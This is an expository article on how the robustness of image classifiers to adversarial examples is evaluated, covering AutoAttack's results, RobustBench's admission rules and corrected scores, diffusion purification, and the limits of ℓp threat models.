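AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than reported for 48 of the 49 models. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The exception was a defense by Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and a reported 52.81%. They had used 180 restarts of a PGD variant, which took much more computation than AutoAttack.

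The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. Besides those already mentioned, it includes a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images, one of two that Wang and Zhang trained with another variant of adversarial training, and one that Pang and colleagues trained with a new loss and no adversarial training. All figures are percentages, and CE stands for cross-entropy.

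| Model | Clean | Reported | Auto-PGD, CE | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Qin and colleagues | 86.28 | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
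| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

Zhang and Xu's defense would rank first by the reported figures and Wang and Zhang's second, both about 20 points ahead of the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, both fall behind it, so a researcher who trusted the reported figures would have built on the wrong ideas.

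The model of Pang and colleagues shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the attack's loss function. Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy, almost as much as on clean images, but 0% with targeted DLR. Even without DLR, an evaluator would have had reason to doubt the cross-entropy result, because the black-box Square Attack lowered accuracy far more than the white-box attack with cross-entropy did.

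Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. The robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 points above the lowest measured by any single attack on the same model. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. On the models of Carmon et al. and Qin et al., adding the other three attacks to targeted DLR lowered the measured accuracy by only 0.01 points. On Wang and Zhang's model, the attacks broke different images, so the combined accuracy was more than 2 points lower than under any single attack. Square Attack was the strongest on all nine MNIST models and on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense with a discontinuous output, on which FAB broke no images.

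Croce and Hein modified the suite for randomized defenses. They averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step (the EOT technique) and used the untargeted losses. Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the network. Croce and Hein generally left out FAB, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. Cross-entropy was the least dependable loss on the deterministic models but did best on the randomized ones, because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the predicted label has changed.

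All nine results were below the reported accuracy, seven of them by more than 10 points. The largest drop, from 47.6% to 9.9% at 8/255, was for JEM-10, a model by Grathwohl and colleagues, though Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the 47.6% from results at other limits. AutoAttack still requires some judgment, since the user has to recognize that a defense is random and switch to the modified suite.

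### How well the suite has held up

Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not present it as the ultimate attack. Their own results showed why it should not be the only test. In the standard suite, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 20.4%. With twice the queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

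AutoAttack became the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. Later comparisons suggest that it measures the robustness of adversarially trained networks very accurately.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine networks, allowing each attack 2,000 passes per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest successful change any attack found. They scored each attack by how close it came to these best results across all limits on the size of the change, so an attack that matched them at every limit would score 100%. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack averaged 100%, which supports running several. The study excluded Square Attack because that attack uses no gradients.

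Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, applied a similar score to AutoAttack as a whole. They also built combinations of attacks, tuned on 17 adversarially trained networks and tested on 13 others. On those 13, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% for ℓ∞. The new combination, with up to 12,000 passes per image, matched or beat it on 10, though there was little room for improvement. AutoAttack was weaker for ℓ2, where its lowest score was 93.7%. These scores only compare attacks with one another. If a defense caused every attack in the pool to miss many adversarial examples, AutoAttack could score 100% and still greatly overestimate the robust accuracy.

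MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues, addresses a weakness in how AutoAttack chooses its nine target classes. The class with the second-highest logit can be harder to reach than a lower-ranked class whose logit rises faster as the image changes. For each of the 100 classes with the highest logits, MALT divides the gap between that class's logit and the correct class's logit by the size of the gap's gradient, much as FAB does. It then runs Auto-PGD with targeted DLR on the nine classes with the smallest ratios. In one ImageNet example, the attack succeeded with the class ranked 52nd by logit.

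MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more, in about a fifth of the time on ImageNet. It lowered the measured robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. The largest reduction on any of the nine networks tested was 0.07 points. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks can be dropped on such networks without loss, which is good evidence that AutoAttack's figures for them are close to what current attacks can achieve.

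The next entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same leading network after training. The modified network has a robust accuracy of 44.78% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 2 points. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA lowers that to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

Also, results from a fixed suite are comparable only if everyone runs the same code. Cinà and colleagues found that Auto-PGD for the ℓ1 distance scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original implementation and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library. The library's version used five random starts by default instead of one and ran out of passes. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise checking an implementation before relying on it.

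Some researchers shorten the suite to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) left out FAB, cut the Auto-PGD runs from 100 steps to 40 and tested 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that the resulting figures are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. A weaker attack raises the measured accuracy, but testing so few images adds a random error of nearly a point in either direction. For two of Wang's three CIFAR-100 baselines, the shortened run gave a lower figure than the leaderboard, 38.6% against 39.18% and 31.5% against 31.91%. Wang's own defense improves on these baselines by 0.8 and 1.8 points, and on the leading network by 0.4. Testing every model on the same images removes much of the random error from these comparisons, but they would still overstate the improvement if the shortened attack worked less well on the new defense than on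 the old one.

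## RobustBench, 2020 to 2026: admission rules, corrected scores and what the threat models omit

In 2020 Croce, Hein and six colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and too few did. RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, on every model themselves, so defenses can be ranked by a single test. They also add any stronger attack results that others send in. They accept only the kinds of model on which they expect AutoAttack to work, so that its scores are reliable.

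### Admission rules

Croce and colleagues set three restrictions on RobustBench entries, each meant to exclude a type of defense that tends to stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

- The model's gradients with respect to the image must in general not be zero. Defenses that round or encode colour values, such as thermometer encoding, give gradient attacks nothing to follow. The evaluator then needs black-box attacks, which are weaker, or BPDA, which is hard to standardize because someone has to choose a stand-in for each defense.
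- The model must give the same output whenever it receives the same image. EOT often copes with randomness, but not always. A randomized model may also label an image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
- The model must not run an optimization loop while classifying, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually need hand-made loss functions.

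The first restriction probably excludes little of value, since Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defense that relied only on zero gradients. The second may exclude more, because randomness can improve robustness, as they acknowledge, and some certification methods depend on it.

The designers must also have published a paper or preprint and must give the maintainers the model's trained weights, though the weights don't have to be public. Designers who haven't yet shared them may submit their own AutoAttack result, but the maintainers mark the entry as unverified and may remove it later.

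Croce and colleagues admit that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable figures for some defenses to doubtful figures for all, and promised to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types. When they wrote, the best entries for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 were all variants of adversarial training. But the leaderboard can't show that adversarial training beats every other approach, because the rules exclude some of the alternatives.

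### Diffusion purification, an excluded family

One of these rivals is diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The purifier adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise, often in dozens of steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The random noise violates the second restriction. The repeated denoising, though not strictly an optimization loop, creates a similar problem for an attacker who needs gradients.

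*ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier adaptive tests of the purifier DiffPure insufficient to measure its robustness. It instead used PGD with full gradients, many iterations and many EOT draws. Computing these gradients requires the intermediate results of every denoising step, which can exceed the computer's memory, so the attack stores only some of them and recomputes the others as needed.

BPDA with the identity function avoids the memory problem but approximates these defenses poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, so the identity function approximates them well. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. If BPDA fails against one of them, the poor approximation may be the reason.

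Kassis and colleagues argued in 2025 that flawed gradients and too few random draws had inflated the published results. They released DiffBreak, which computes the gradients correctly. According to Talluri's summary in *AUTO-ART* (2026), the purifiers' robustness collapsed under the corrected attack, even when the defense took a majority vote over several purified copies. Talluri adds that a second group independently confirmed the finding.

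DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which diffusion models have difficulty removing. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack left two standard purifiers with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figure isn't comparable with RobustBench's, because the attack limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓp distance. The dispute remains open because a new purifier proposed in the same paper did much better in its designers' own tests.

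*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who also knows the random numbers that the purifier will draw. Under this attack, purifiers could not remove adversarial changes. Their robustness had come from randomness, which kept the attacker from finding an effective direction. This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box one, so the result doesn't refute the original robustness claims. It supports RobustBench's caution, however, because the measured robustness of such a defense depends heavily on how well the attack averages over the randomness.

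### A warning flag and its limits

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that satisfy the rules. Croce and colleagues noticed this with k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and gradients become unreliable for finding adversarial examples.

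The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and the black-box Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction. When a black-box attack succeeds on so many images where white-box attacks failed, it is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. RobustBench links to an adaptive attack that reduced the robust accuracy of a different k-Winners-Take-All network to 0.16%.

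Croce and colleagues automated the check for this warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. RobustBench then marks the AutoAttack figure as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers look for a better attack. Other automatic warnings appear when a model seems to break the admission rules.

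The flag can easily miss a moderate overestimate, because Square Attack is usually much weaker than the gradient attacks. On Carmon and colleagues' network, for example, accuracy was about 7 points higher under Square Attack than under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. If masking makes the gradient attacks fail on another 2% of images, Square Attack may fail on nearly all of those too.

### The AutoAttack and best-known columns

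RobustBench has one column for a model's AutoAttack result and another for its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. It ranks models by the second column, and anyone can submit a stronger attack.

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 had 99 rows, and the two figures differed in 16 of them. Eleven of the 16 are ordinary adversarially trained networks from three papers. The networks' designers had run an additional attack, which lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. MALT's reductions on similar networks were also tiny.

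The other five rows involve a change to how the network computes its answer, and most of their corrections are larger. The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table below compares this network and two other adversarially trained networks, one by Peng and colleagues and one by Rebuffi and colleagues, with modified versions that other researchers built. All figures are percentages.

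| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71 | 73.71 | no |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 | no |
| Peng and colleagues | 71.07 | 71.07 | no |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 72.08 | 68.94 | no |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.58 | 66.56 | no |
| The same network with a neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | yes |

A neural ODE is a part of a network that computes its output by numerically solving a differential equation. Adding one to Rebuffi and colleagues' network seemed to raise robust accuracy by 4.7 points. Evaluators then ran Auto-PGD on the original network and tested the resulting images on the modified one. Together with AutoAttack, these images reduced the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, more than 2 points below the original's. The neural ODE had made adversarial images harder to find with AutoAttack, but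 those made using the original network still worked.

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values around their average. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to add 1.6 points to the leading network's robust accuracy, enough for first place. Auto-PGD with BPDA removed the gain, though the flag had not signalled a problem. MeanSparse probably passed the first admission rule because the rule requires only that gradients be non-zero "in general", and an operation can flatten some values inside a network while leaving a usable gradient overall.

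The same correction applies to all six MeanSparse networks in the model list published by Croce and colleagues. These networks appear in the ℓ∞ tables for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and in the ℓ2 table for CIFAR-10. Each one's best known robust accuracy is 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than that of the network it was built on, so the scores give no evidence that MeanSparse helps. The smaller differences don't prove that it does harm, because evaluators attacked the modified networks more thoroughly than some of the originals.

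Matching figures in the two columns are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. For most of the 83 remaining rows, the table lists no evaluation besides AutoAttack, so the columns may agree only because nobody has submitted a stronger one. The score of one small network is much better supported, because its designers trained it so that its robustness could be proved. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. However, it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

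### Progress under one attack

RobustBench applies the same test to old and new models, so it shows progress better than the accuracies reported in the original papers. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 66.56% in 2021, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.14% to 92.23% and then 93.68%, close to the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for an ordinary network.

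Much of the gain came from larger networks and more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images made by image generators, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The best entry listed without extra or synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, which is 14 points above the 2018 network, so better training methods and architectures probably helped as well.

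The leading network of 2024 was still first in April 2026, and RobustBench listed no CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entry from 2025 or 2026. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models, but the table alone doesn't show which.

### Attacked images that no longer show their original class

RobustBench treats the original label as correct however the attacker changes the image. Bartoldson and colleagues questioned this after estimating how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images of perfect quality, it becomes

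L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This is an extrapolation far beyond anything they trained, and it assumes that training methods don't improve.

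They then examined whether people would also mislabel the images that the networks still got wrong. Their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then classified the clean versions. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit predicted by the formula.

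Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

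Only three people labelled the images, all from the research team, and the 90.46% figure depends on an assumption about images they never classified. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that people find some of them ambiguous before any attack. The 727 images came from attacks on one network, so they can't be used as a general list of images to drop. But the study shows that a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what people see, contrary to the assumption behind the limit.

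The problem may get worse as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is itself robust. RobustBench's figures can be too high when an attack misses adversarial images, and too low when images that no longer show their original class are counted as the model's errors.

Networks could reach higher robust accuracy and still not see as people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and altered it without limit until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted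 a narrower range of images, but even the most robust accepted far more than people would. RobustBench doesn't test for this, because its attacks start from a real photograph and stay close to it.

### Changes outside the threat model

Each adversarial table on RobustBench covers one dataset, one way of measuring distance and one limit on how far an image can be changed. The maintainers choose the threat model to match the one used in training, so a network is tested on the kind of change it was trained on. Its score doesn't show how accurate it would be against a larger change, a rotation or a printed patch stuck on an object. Most of the tables use the tiny CIFAR images. The ImageNet table uses larger photographs and a different limit, 4/255, so its figures aren't comparable with those for CIFAR.

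MultiRobustBench, published by Dai and colleagues in 2023, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri's summary, average robustness across attacks had improved, but accuracy was below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model. This result depends on which attacks and strengths the benchmark includes, since no model can withstand unlimited changes. Even so, it shows that a good score against one attack type guarantees little about the others.

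RobustBench has separate tables for common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. No attacker chooses these changes, and the score is the average accuracy over corruption types and severities. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 74.4% of 1,000 images correctly in the heaviest fog, while three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Averaged over all the corruptions, however, the ordinary network has 73.46% accuracy and the ℓ∞ network of Rebuffi and colleagues has 82.82%. Training against small adversarial changes can therefore improve accuracy on many corruptions while sharply reducing it on one of them.

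Croce and colleagues regard resistance to small ℓp changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They also argue that it is worth studying for reasons beyond security, because networks trained to resist such changes can be easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks, and can be more robust to some changes that were absent from training. In their comparison, networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on images from other sources.

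The same comparison found drawbacks that a single score does not show. Most ℓ∞-robust networks were underconfident, giving their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy warranted, and many were worse than ordinary networks at recognizing images that belonged to none of their classes. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer under ℓ∞ attacks. Croce and colleagues state that a good result on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use, because the image changes it tests may not represent all realistic threats.
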